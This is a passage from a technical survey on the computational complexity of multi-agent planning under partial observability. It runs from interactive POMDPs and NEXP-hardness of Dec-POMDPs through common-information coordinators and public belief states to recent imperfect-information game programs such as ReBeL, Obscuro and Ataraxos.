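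### Objections to cutting off the hierarchy

A finite hierarchy has to stop somewhere, and its predictions can depend entirely on where. In the guessing game with $v<1$, suppose each player is sure that the other reasons exactly one level below:

| Level | Player | Expects the other to | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann | guess at random | Match the state |
| 1 | Bob | match the state | Guess that she matched |
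| 2 | Ann | guess that she matched | Do not match |
| 3 | Bob | not match | Guess that she did not match |
| 4 | Ann | guess that she did not match | Match the state |

The pattern repeats after four levels, so adding more levels never leads to the equilibrium, in which Ann matches half the time. For $v>1$ the choice of level makes no difference, because matching is best for Ann whatever Bob does. The framework allows a player to spread their belief over several levels, but this requires a prior over models, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave the choice of prior open.

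They also acknowledge that a player at any finite level may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. A player who was optimal against everyone would have to model opponents who model that same player, which leads to an impossibility result about self-reference, similar to the result that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. Mertens and Zamir showed in 1985 that an infinite hierarchy is mathematically well defined, but Garrido-Merchán points out that no finite model of an opponent can represent it.

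The case for interactive POMDPs rests partly on the weaknesses of equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium does not specify what a player should do if the others are not following it. The rescuers face both problems when the penalty for splitting up is 20. An interactive POMDP at least gives each rescuer an optimal action for any belief about the partner. But those beliefs may be wrong, and rescuers who each respond optimally to a wrong belief can still enter different doors.

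Learning may correct such beliefs over a long interaction. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cite Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result for repeated games, which requires that the players' initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. This is hard to guarantee when each player's behaviour depends on the other's beliefs, because a prior that covers every simple opponent may assign zero probability to one who is learning in the same way.

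## How much harder planning becomes with more players

Two rescuers who can meet beforehand can agree on a complete plan for each of them, so neither has to guess the other's strategy. They then carry out the plans separately, each seeing only their own signals. A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a problem of this kind, in which the players share one reward but not their signals. Finding the best pair of plans is still much harder, in the worst case, than finding the best plan for one player.

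### Counting policies

Suppose each player has two actions and two possible signals, and acts for three steps. A player acts once before any signal, once after one of two signals, and once after one of four sequences of two signals. A deterministic policy picks an action for each of these $1+2+4=7$ situations, so there are $2^7=128$ such policies. (Past actions add no further situations, because a player following a deterministic policy can work them out from the signals.) Two players have $128^2=16{,}384$ joint policies.

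| Steps | Policies for one player | Joint policies for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | about $4.6\times10^{18}$ |
| 10 | about $9\times10^{307}$ | about $8\times10^{615}$ |

The number of situations grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so the number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

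The number of policies grows doubly exponentially even with one player, so that growth alone does not explain why planning for two is harder. A lone player does not need to compare whole policies, because the best action after one history does not depend on what the player would have done after another. A computer can therefore search one branch at a time, reusing the same memory, which is why the single-agent problem is in PSPACE.

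With two players, the branches depend on each other. Ann does not know what Bob has heard, so her action has to suit every history he may have. The same is true of Bob's actions and Ann's histories. If a computer erased Ann's action after finishing one branch, it would need that action again in the next, where she has heard the same thing but Bob has heard something else.

### Exponential time

EXP, also called EXPTIME, is the class of problems solvable in exponential time (at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the length of the input). NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. NEXP is to EXP what NP is to P. EXP contains PSPACE, and NEXP contains EXP. Since P is smaller than EXP, it is also smaller than NEXP. Most theorists believe that EXP is smaller than NEXP, in which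 case the hardest problems in NEXP take more than exponential time.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that planning in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents of two or more, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Their paper, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, was a conference paper in 2000 and went online later.

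The easier half is showing that the problem is in NEXP. A joint policy that earns at least the required reward proves that the answer is "yes". Since every history is shorter than the number of states, each agent's policy has at most exponentially many entries. Once the policies are fixed, a computer can calculate the expected reward by going through all the joint histories.

### A test with tiles

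For the other half, Bernstein and colleagues use a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete. The task is to cover an $n\times n$ grid with square tiles of given types. Rules specify which types may be placed side by side, which may be placed one above the other, and which type must go in the top left corner. The input gives $n$ in binary, so a short input can describe an enormous grid. For example, writing 1,024 takes 11 binary digits, but a grid with sides of that length has more than a million squares.

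The puzzle becomes a Dec-POMDP as follows. Chance picks two squares and reveals the first only to Ann and the second only to Bob, one binary digit at a time. Each then names a tile without hearing the other's answer. They get a reward of 0 if their answers pass four checks, and −1 otherwise:

1. If both have the same square, they name the same tile.
2. If Ann has the corner, she names the tile required there.
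3. If Ann's square is immediately to the left of Bob's, the rules allow their tiles side by side.
4. If Ann's square is immediately above Bob's, the rules allow her tile above his.

Each player's policy assigns a tile to every square, so it is a tiling. If a consistent tiling exists, Ann and Bob can both answer from it and never lose. Conversely, if their expected reward is 0, they never fail on any pair of squares. Their two tilings must then be identical to pass the first check, and that tiling must obey the rules to pass the others. The best expected reward is therefore 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

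The translation must also keep the Dec-POMDP small, so the state cannot store the two squares. For $n=1{,}024$ there are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs. Instead, the Dec-POMDP reveals one binary digit per step, alternating between Ann's square and Bob's and starting with the least significant digits. The state records only what is needed for the checks. To test whether the squares are the same, it records whether any two corresponding digits have differed. The test for adjacent squares uses the fact that adding 1 to a binary number turns the 1s at its end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the rest unchanged, as when 0111 becomes 1000. The state records whether the digits have followed this pattern so far. Revealing both squares takes 40 steps when $n$ is 1,024.

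### Why one agent could not be tested this way

Suppose the tiles are black and white, the grid is four squares wide, and the corner must be black. For any two neighbouring tiles in a row, the left one must be black and the right one white. Columns have no rules. This puzzle has no solution, because the second tile in a row would have to be white, since it is to the right of the first, and black, since it is to the left of the third.

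Ann and Bob do best by answering from a tiling that alternates black and white in every row. Each of the four rows then has one failing pair among the 256 equally likely pairs of squares, so their expected reward is $-4/256$, or about −0.016.

An agent who saw both squares would never lose. It could name white for the second square if that square is the right-hand neighbour of the first, and black otherwise. These answers pass every check even though they don't come from a tiling. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) similarly notes that agents who know they have the same square can give an identical answer agreed in advance. The test works only because each agent must answer without knowing what the other was asked.

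Bernstein and colleagues link their result to work by Babai, Fortnow and Lund on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time questions powerful but untrustworthy provers. The verifier can check answers to problems in PSPACE with one prover, and to problems in NEXP with two provers who cannot talk to each other.

In a large grid, a single bad pair hardly affects the expected reward. For $n=1{,}024$, the pair lowers it by less than a trillionth, so this construction shows only that extremely precise answers are hard to get. But Rabinovich and colleagues proved in 2003 that approximate solutions are also hard to find, as reported in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026).

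### When the team as a whole knows the state

In the tile test, part of the state is hidden from both agents. Planning is also NEXP-complete in a Dec-MDP, a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' signals taken together always reveal the state. The conference paper proved this for three or more agents by adding an agent who sees everything but can do nothing. The two-agent case remained open until the journal version, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, also titled *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the same result for it.

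Someone must now see how the two squares are related, but an agent who saw this before answering could cheat. In the new construction, Ann and Bob name their tiles first and then repeat their squares digit by digit. The relation between the squares is computed from these repeated digits, when it is too late to change a tile. To discourage the agents from misreporting their squares, the state stores one randomly chosen digit of each square, and repeating that digit wrongly brings a penalty of 1. Bob can see which of Ann's digits is stored, but Ann can't, so she has to repeat all of them correctly. The same is true with their roles reversed.

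This gives Bob one digit of Ann's square. If it differs from his own, he knows their squares differ and could safely answer from another tiling. The proof therefore uses only the cases where the digits match. These cases are enough to enforce every rule, because two neighbouring squares always share at least one digit.

A single agent who received both signals would face an ordinary MDP, which is P-complete. Dividing the information between two agents thus moves the problem from P to NEXP, even when their combined signals reveal the full state. Since P is smaller than NEXP, the two-agent problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved this for single-agent POMDPs.

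Garrido-Merchán also concludes that no polynomial-time method can turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size unless PSPACE and NEXP are equal, so any exact reduction to a single planner must make some problems larger by more than a polynomial factor. The hardness result also holds without the limit on the horizon, although the exact complexity class is then unknown. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable because it includes the single-agent case.

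### Two teams against each other

In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007) add a second team of the same size. They ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever policies the second team follows. The policies are deterministic and may use the full history of signals, and the number of steps equals the length of the model's description in bits. For teams of two or more, the problem is complete for $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$ (NEXP with an NP oracle).

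An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question from a given class in one step. An NP oracle answers questions in NP, and a computer with exponential time can ask it exponentially long questions.

Such a computer can solve the team problem by guessing the first team's policies and building them into a larger game whose states record the whole history. The second team then needs no memory, since each member's current signal can include everything that member has seen. Its reply is therefore a table no bigger than the larger game. Whether a successful reply exists is an NP question about this exponentially large game, and the oracle answers it in one step.

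Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove hardness using a puzzle about tiling two grids. The goal is to tile the first grid so that no consistent tiling of the second has the first grid's bottom row as its top row. The first team answers questions about the first grid, and the second team answers questions about the second. The first team's total is 0 if both teams tile consistently and the rows match, and positive if the second team cannot continue the first team's tiling.

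Each team needs two members because their answers are checked against each other. A single member would see every question and could fake a tiling. With a single player on one or both sides, the problem is still in $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$, but Goldsmith and Mundhenk left its exact complexity open, and so did Allen eight years later.

The restriction to deterministic policies matters. Suppose Ann hides behind one of three doors and Bob opens one. She gets 1 if he misses her and −1 if he finds her. Whichever door she chooses, Bob could open it, so she has no winning policy in Goldsmith and Mundhenk's sense. If she hid at random, she would earn 1/3 on average.

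Allen also objects that the question counts every reply by the second team, including those that ruin the second team itself. In Allen's version, the first team needs a policy that can earn a positive reward and does so against every reply from which the second team also gains. This problem is again complete for $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$, this time for teams of any size, even one player against one. An opponent who wants a positive reward can serve as the second witness, because both players lose when their tiles are inconsistent.

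### One against one with mixed strategies

A zero-sum game between two players who may randomise is easier to solve. If both have perfect memory, a computer can find optimal mixed strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play. Garrido-Merchán credits this result to Koller and Megiddo (1992). But the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and two signals for each player, ten steps give $16^{10}$ joint histories, or about 1.1 trillion.

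Von Stengel's sequence form represents a mixed strategy by giving, for each sequence of a player's own actions and signals, the probability that the player would take those actions if those signals arrived. Ten steps require 699,050 of these probabilities, whereas assigning one to each deterministic policy would require $9\times10^{307}$. The expected reward is linear in the sequence probabilities when the opponent's strategy is fixed, so linear programming can find the optimum.

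The computation takes exponential time overall, and planning for two partners probably takes longer. Each player in the zero-sum game has a single memory and needs only a guarantee against the worst reply, whereas a team resembles one player with a faulty memory, who acts as Ann and then as Bob without recalling what Ann saw. Koller and Megiddo also proved that without perfect memory, deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even when measured against the size of the game tree.

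If two opponents both see the state, planning doesn't require a tree. Value iteration approximates the value of the game in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. But comparing the exact value with a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

### Finding an equilibrium when interests are mixed

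When the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed, the usual aim is an equilibrium. Every finite game has one, so the difficulty is finding it. The relevant complexity class is PPAD, the class of search problems whose solution must exist because of a parity argument. In the standard example, a huge network has at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given a point where a path begins, another point must exist where a path ends or begins, but following the path to its end may take exponentially many steps.

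Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete even if the game has one step, no hidden state and a fully written-out payoff table. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2009, and most theorists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. A game with private signals is at least as hard when difficulty is measured against the size of its game tree, which is exponentially larger than the model.

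Adding a third player removes the computational advantage of zero-sum games. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the others'. Finding an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games is therefore at least as hard as finding one in general two-player games. Cai and Daskalakis found an important exception. If each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, and all the players' payoffs always total zero, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players.

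Another way to make the problem easier is to accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time when the payoff table is given. This relaxation helps less in sequential games. According to Garrido-Merchán, Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2023 that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the recommendations must depend only on the current state. This holds with two players who take turns and see everything, although the weakest version of the result relies on an extra conjecture. A polynomial-time algorithm exists if the recommendations can change over time.

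### What makes planning for a team easier

Adding agents does not raise the complexity class of planning if the agents have no memory. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that finding good policies that react only to the latest signal is NP-complete for a team of any size, as it is for a lone agent. Such a policy is a short table, so a computer can check a proposed set of policies in polynomial time. With two signals and two actions, a pair of agents has only 16 joint policies, however long the horizon. But the reward lost by forgetting earlier signals can be arbitrarily large, even for one agent.

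Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found easier cases in which the agents keep their memory but barely affect each other. Their example is a pair of robots that want to meet on a grid. Each knows its own position, cannot see the other, and sometimes fails to move. Three conditions hold:

- Neither robot's actions affect where the other ends up.
- Neither robot's actions or position affect the other's signals.
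- The two positions together make up the whole state.

A robot's past positions then contain no information about its partner, so it can choose optimally using only its current position and the time. With ten positions and ten steps, it has to plan for 100 situations instead of more than a billion possible histories. Finding the best joint policy under these conditions is NP-complete.

The problem becomes P-complete if there is only one meeting place and every move carries the same penalty. Each robot can then solve its own MDP for the quickest route. With several possible meeting places, the robots can do this for each place and pick the best, provided that neither would ever gain by switching on the way. This condition can fail because a robot that has had bad luck might do better to head for another site, but it cannot tell its partner.

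The conditions are easy to break. An obstacle that the robots can push from either side links their movements, and a torch that one robot carries changes what the other sees. Unknown terrain breaks the third condition, and Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether the problem is then easier than NEXP. Having a goal does not make the problem easier without the other conditions.

Communication without penalty can also remove the gap. If the agents in a Dec-MDP can share all their signals at every step, they all know the state and planning is P-complete. If sending messages reduces the reward, the agents must also plan when to send them, and Goldman and Zilberstein found that allowing communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied.

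### Uncertain probabilities as an opponent

A lone decision maker who does not know the transition probabilities can also face a game. If the decision maker has a prior over the probabilities, the problem is still a POMDP, with the probabilities as part of the hidden state. A decision maker who knows only a range for each probability may instead solve a robust POMDP, which means planning for the worst case, as if an opponent chose the probabilities from those ranges.

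Suppose a robot slips with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Planning for the worst case is like playing against an opponent who picks either 0.1 or 0.3 after each of the robot's actions. The opponent can produce any probability in between by choosing at random. For example, picking each value with equal probability gives 0.2.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proved that the translation also works in reverse. To turn any game of this turn-based kind into a robust POMDP, the proof replaces each set of moves available to the opponent with a range of probabilities whose extreme points are the results of those moves. Because an opponent in a game may see a new signal just before moving, the proof also adds a step in which the decision maker has no real choice. Both translations take polynomial time,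 so the two problems are equally hard up to a polynomial factor.

The equivalence requires that the worst case can differ at every step and that the uncertainty about one state and action does not restrict the probabilities for another. Each range must consist of all mixtures of a finite list of distributions. The aim must be an ω-regular objective, a condition on the whole infinite course of events, such as reaching a target, avoiding a bad state forever or returning to a base infinitely often. For total rewards, earlier work had shown only how to turn robust problems into games.

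The equivalence transfers known results about games to robust POMDPs. Deciding whether the agent can meet an objective in every possible course of events is EXP-complete. Whether it can meet the objective with at least a given probability is undecidable, even for reaching a target when the probabilities are known. If both sides see the state, this second problem is in both NP and coNP. If both sides see only signals, it is not known whether an algorithm can decide if the agent can reach a target with probability 1.

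In a multi-environment POMDP, the opponent is weaker because it must choose once, at the start, from a finite list of complete models. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that some tractable kinds of POMDP stay tractable in this setting when the horizon is finite.

### The results and their conditions

| Problem | Conditions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
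| One agent, hidden state | Horizon at most the number of states | PSPACE-complete |
| Team with a shared reward | Two or more agents with private signals; horizon below the number of states; holds even if the signals together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Team without memory | Any number of agents; each reacts only to the latest signal; horizon equal to the length of the model's description | NP-complete |
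| Team with independent dynamics | Independent movements and signals; signals together reveal the state; horizon comparable to the number of states | NP-complete |
| Independent team with one goal | As in the row above, with a single goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Team against team | Deterministic policies with memory; a win against every reply; at least two players per team; horizon equal to the length of the model's description | $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$-complete |
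| Team against opponents who must also gain | As in the row above, but for teams of any size | $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$-complete |
| One against one, zero-sum | Mixed strategies; perfect memory; finite horizon | Polynomial in the game tree, which is exponential in the horizon |
| Guaranteed payoff without perfect memory | Game tree given in full | NP-hard |
| Equilibrium with mixed interests | Two players; one step; payoff table given in full | PPAD-complete |
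| Robust POMDP, objective met in every course of events | Separate ranges for each state and action, each with finitely many extreme points; ω-regular objective | EXP-complete |
| Robust POMDP, objective met with a given probability | As in the row above | Undecidable |

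## Restoring a belief state through common information

Players with private signals may still have some information in common. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) used this common information to turn a team's problem into a POMDP with one decision maker. The belief-state method then works again, though with a far larger set of actions.

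### A coordinator who issues prescriptions

Each player's knowledge consists of common information $c$, which everyone knows and knows that the others know, and private information, $m_A$ for Ann and $m_B$ for Bob. A rule fixed in advance determines what the players share after each step, and nobody forgets anything that has become common.

Now imagine a coordinator who sees only $c$. The coordinator can't choose an action for Ann, because her best action depends on her private information. It can give her a prescription $\gamma_A$, a function that assigns an action to everything she may privately know. Ann looks up her own case and acts. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with these parts:

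- The hidden state is $(s,m_A,m_B)$.
- The action is a pair of prescriptions $\gamma=(\gamma_A,\gamma_B)$.
- The signal $z$ is whatever the players add to the common information.
- The reward is the team's expected reward.

The coordinator's belief $\Pi$ is a distribution over the state and everyone's private information, given $c$ and the past prescriptions. The Bellman equation has its usual form:

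$$V_t(\Pi)=\max_{\gamma}\Big[\rho(\Pi,\gamma)+\gamma_d\sum_z\Pr(z\mid\Pi,\gamma)\,V_{t-1}(\Pi^{\gamma,z})\Big],$$

where $\gamma_d$ is the discount factor, written with a subscript to keep it apart from the prescriptions.

This removes the circular dependence between strategies and beliefs. In the guessing game, Bob could not interpret Ann's move without knowing her strategy. A coordinator chose the prescription Ann followed, so it can treat her move as ordinary evidence about what she privately knew.

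The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because all the players know $c$ and the model, so each can compute the same prescriptions and apply their own. Conversely, any set of strategies specifies prescriptions for every $c$. The coordinator can therefore achieve exactly what the team can, and a player can act optimally using only $\Pi$ and their private information, rather than the whole common record.

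Nayyar and colleagues point out that one cannot prove this by studying one player at a time. If Bob's strategy uses the whole common record, Ann may need the whole record to predict him. The coordinator avoids this problem by choosing for both at once.

The two rescuers give a small example. Suppose they share a belief $p$ that the victim is on the left, their private signals are about to arrive, and the penalty for splitting up is 2. Each rescuer has four prescriptions: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left or always go right. Of the 16 pairs, only three are ever needed, and the value is

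$$V(p)=\max(5.36,\;20p-10,\;10-20p).$$

Both decision makers should follow their signals when $p$ is between 0.232 and 0.768, and otherwise ignore them and enter the more likely door. The value function is convex with finitely many linear pieces, as it is for a single decision maker.

### What prescriptions cost

Common information can make the search much smaller. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two players share one binary signal, each also has a private binary signal, and each chooses between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of shared and private signals, so each player has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs. The coordinator compares 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in all.

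The saving disappears when a lot of information stays private. A player with $|A|$ actions and $M$ possible pieces of private information has $|A|^M$ prescriptions. A rescuer has only 4, but Garrido-Merchán counts $4^8=65{,}536$ for a player with four actions and eight private signals. Three such players have about $2.8\times10^{14}$ combinations of prescriptions at a single step. Team planning is still NEXP-hard, and the difficulty now lies in the number of prescriptions.

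Regular sharing limits the growth in the number of possible prescriptions. Suppose each player has two possible actions and two possible signals at each step, and the players reveal everything to one another after a fixed delay. A player's private information then consists only of their most recent signals, because their recent actions can be worked out from those signals and the prescriptions. Each player has 4 possible prescriptions with a delay of one step, 16 with two, 256 with three and about 4.3 billion with five, however long the process runs.

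### Occupancy states

In a Dec-POMDP without communication or public signals, the players have no common information beyond the model and their plan. The coordinator therefore never learns anything, so it has to choose the whole sequence of prescriptions in advance. Its belief is an occupancy state, a distribution $\xi(s,h)$ over the state $s$ and the players' joint history $h$.

Garrido-Merchán writes out the common-information belief for the rescuers just after their signals arrive. The case "victim on the left, both signals left" has probability 0.32, each of the two cases with one wrong signal has 0.08, and the case with two wrong signals has 0.02. The four corresponding cases with the victim on the right have the same probabilities.

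If the players follow the joint prescription $\delta$, the next occupancy state is

$$\xi'(s',(h,a,o))=\sum_s\xi(s,h)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\quad\text{when }a=\delta(h),$$

and zero for any other $a$. Here $a$ and $o$ cover all the players' actions and signals. Chance no longer affects which occupancy state comes next, because $\xi'$ already includes every possible signal with its probability. Planning becomes a search for the best sequence of prescriptions in a deterministic process.

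Once all the remaining prescriptions are fixed, each pair of state and joint history has an expected future reward $\alpha(s,h)$, and the plan's value is $\sum_{s,h}\xi(s,h)\,\alpha(s,h)$, which is linear in $\xi$. With a finite horizon, the value function is therefore piecewise linear and convex, as in a POMDP. This property let researchers adapt point-based methods such as HSVI to teams.

The vectors are very long, however. With two states and two signals for each of two players, an occupancy state can give positive probability to about two million cases after ten steps, even if the prescriptions are deterministic. The players don't have to track the occupancy state while acting, since each follows their own part of the finished plan.

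### When only one opponent is informed

When the players' interests are opposed, no coordinator can choose for both sides. The easiest case is a game in which only one player has private information.

Suppose chance picks the state once, only the row player sees it, and the two players then repeat the same game many times. Both see all the actions, but the column player does not see the payoffs. Let $p$ be the column player's initial belief that the state is L, and let $u(p)$ be the value of one round if the row player does not use the private information. Aumann and Maschler proved in the 1960s that the long-run average value is $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, the concave envelope of $u$, defined as the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$.

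The row player can secure this amount by revealing only some of its information. In the three-column game from Renault's survey, $u$ is 0 at $p=1/2$ and 1 at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$. The row player can choose the top row forever with probability 3/4 in state L and 1/4 in state R, and otherwise the bottom row forever. If the column player sees the top row, the belief in L rises to 3/4, and at that belief the three columns give the row player 3, 1 and 1 on average. If the column player sees the bottom row, the belief falls to 1/4, and the row player again gets at least 1 on average. The row player therefore gets at least 1 per round, whereas revealing everything or revealing nothing would yield 0.

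The row player can't do better in the long run because the column player's belief can't keep changing by much. The expected squared changes in the belief add up to at most $p(1-p)$, so over $n$ rounds the average expected change is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Starting from even odds, this bound is 0.005 for 10,000 rounds. In most rounds the row player must therefore behave almost identically in both states, and earns little more than $u$ at the current belief. These beliefs average to $p$, and the highest average of $u$ over beliefs that average to $p$ is the concave envelope of $u$ at $p$.

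In the game with $u(p)=p(1-p)$, $u$ is concave, so it equals its envelope and the row player should reveal nothing. At even odds, the row player does this by choosing each row half the time, whatever the state, and gets an average of 0.25. A row player who always chose the row that pays in the true state would expect 0.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If $u(p)=-p(1-p)$ instead, the envelope is zero and the row player should reveal the state immediately.

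Private information is worth more per round when fewer rounds remain. Starting from even odds, the $p(1-p)$ game has a total value of 0.5 for one round, 0.75 for two and 1 for three. In each case, an optimal strategy for the row player is to hide the information until the last round and use it then. The average value per round is 0.5, 0.375 and 0.333 respectively, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of rounds grows.

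### Solving one-sided games

Alpha-vectors also appear when only one player knows the state. Once the column player fixes a strategy, the informed row player chooses the best reply in each state separately. The column player's strategy therefore has one worst-case total per state. These totals form an alpha-vector, since the strategy's worst case at any belief is their average weighted by that belief.

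For two rounds of the $p(1-p)$ game, four such vectors are enough: (2, 0), (1, ½), (½, 1) and (0, 2), where the first entry is the total in state L. The column player wants a low payoff, so the value at each belief is the smallest of the four vectors' averages under that belief. To get (1, ½), the column player chooses a column at random in the first round, then chooses at random again if the top row appeared, or chooses the first column if the bottom row appeared. At even odds, this limits the expected total to 0.75 whatever the row player does. No finite list was enough when neither player was informed.

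Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček extended HSVI to general one-sided games in 2017. In these games the state may change, and the informed player sees both the state and everything the other player sees. The algorithm needs only the uninformed player's belief, because the informed player can calculate it too. The main change from single-agent HSVI is that each backup solves a small game by linear programming, since both players may need to randomise. The algorithm uses the informed player's strategy from this solution to calculate the next belief.

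### Public belief states

In poker both players have private cards, but both see the betting. A public belief state consists of the public record and, for each player, a distribution over what that player may privately hold. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player always checks with a jack or a queen, and checks with a king two thirds of the time. After a check, an onlooker who sees no cards should assign a probability of 0.375 to the jack, 0.375 to the queen and 0.25 to the king.

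The public belief state is the coordinator's belief again, but with two opposed coordinators choosing prescriptions. Everyone can calculate it as long as both strategies are common knowledge. The game can then restart from any public belief state, just as chess can restart from any position.

ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns to play by searching from these states:

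1. From the current public belief state, build a tree of the next few moves.
2. Choose provisional strategies for the tree, calculate the public belief at each endpoint, and estimate its value with a neural network.
3. Raise the probability of actions that would have earned more. This changes the beliefs at the endpoints, so evaluate them again and repeat many times.
4. Train the network on the resulting values, move to one of the endpoints and search again.

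Step 3 uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). In two-player zero-sum games, the players' strategies, averaged over all repetitions, approach an equilibrium. Student of Games, which Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, also uses CFR and a network that evaluates public beliefs. It alternates between improving the strategies and adding promising moves to the tree, rather than fixing the tree in advance. It can play poker, chess and Go. In games without hidden information, such as chess and Go, the public belief state is the position.

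Texas hold'em suits these methods because a player has only 1,326 possible starting hands, so the two distributions are small. In games with more hidden information, they become too large to store.

### Recent results with much more hidden information

Two recent programs beat the best human players at games that are too large for public beliefs. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, which plays fog-of-war chess, a variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A million positions are often consistent with what a player has seen. The set that the players cannot rule out by common knowledge may contain $10^{18}$, because it also includes positions that matter only because of what one player may think the other thinks. In one example, it takes nine levels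 of such reasoning to connect two positions.

Obscuro lists all positions consistent with what its side has seen, samples a few hundred of them and solves a small game built around the sample. It leaves out a position if its side knows that the opponent knows that its side has ruled it out. Obscuro takes its tree-growing method from Student of Games but never computes a public belief. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that the omitted positions can matter, so the method has no general guarantee.

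*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. Ataraxos first learns a policy by playing against itself, then trains a second network to predict the opponent's pieces from what one player can see. The second network only has to produce samples from this private belief. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements, simulates about 1,000 continuations up to 40 moves deep, and shifts probability towards the moves that did well. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the learned one.

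In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for a real-time strategy game by plain self-play, also without public beliefs, and it reached a similar level.

| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obscuro (fog-of-war chess) | Top-ranked human | 16 wins, 4 losses |
| Obscuro | Humans of varying strength | 97 wins, 3 losses |
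| Obscuro | Previous best program | 834 wins, 133 losses, 33 draws |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| Ataraxos | Visitors to the 2025 world championship | 38 wins, 2 losses |
| Generals.io agent | The two strongest humans | 189 wins, 67 losses; 32 wins, 18 losses |

Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him. That makes the result more convincing, but no match can show how much a perfect opponent would win. Good play in practice can also depart from the theory. Obscuro usually restricts itself to its one to three most likely moves, although an equilibrium may require mixing over more. With this restriction, it scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version that mixed much more freely.

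The same approach works for teams. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues report the best results to date in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and wins over the strongest earlier programs in *dou dizhu*, where two players cooperate against a third.

In poker, where public-belief methods already play above human level, much of the recent work tests language models. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a two-player no-limit hold'em tournament in which each of the 45 pairings of ten models plays 20,000 hands. The models play each deal twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. They read the cards and betting history as text and receive no public belief. *PokerSkill* (2026) presents a way for language models to play at expert level without training or equilibrium solvers. Such players are awkward to compare with older programs because the annual computer poker competition ended in 2018, as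 *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) explains. Since 2021, researchers have been able to test their programs online against Slumbot, the competition's last winner.

### Do the zero-sum reductions lose information?

Researchers disagree about whether a game over public beliefs is equivalent to the original. Garrido-Merchán, following Brown and colleagues, calls the two strategically identical and says that an equilibrium of one gives an equilibrium of the other. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) argue in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* that no earlier reduction of these games is lossless, by which they mean that it preserves the equilibria, what each player knows and the value of every pair of strategies.

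They object that public-belief games require players to announce their strategies. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with doubled payoffs for scissors, if the first player announces the equilibrium mixture, "always rock" is an optimal reply, although it is easy to exploit in the original game, where strategies are not announced. The reduction therefore gives the right value but may give an exploitable strategy.

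ReBeL gets around this by acting on a randomly chosen iteration of its CFR calculation, so its play matches the average strategy, which is close to an equilibrium. In 2023, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues proposed another way, which is to add a small reward for randomising, making the best reply unique, and then gradually reduce that reward. Escudie and colleagues accept that this works better in practice but say it isn't guaranteed to recover an exact equilibrium.

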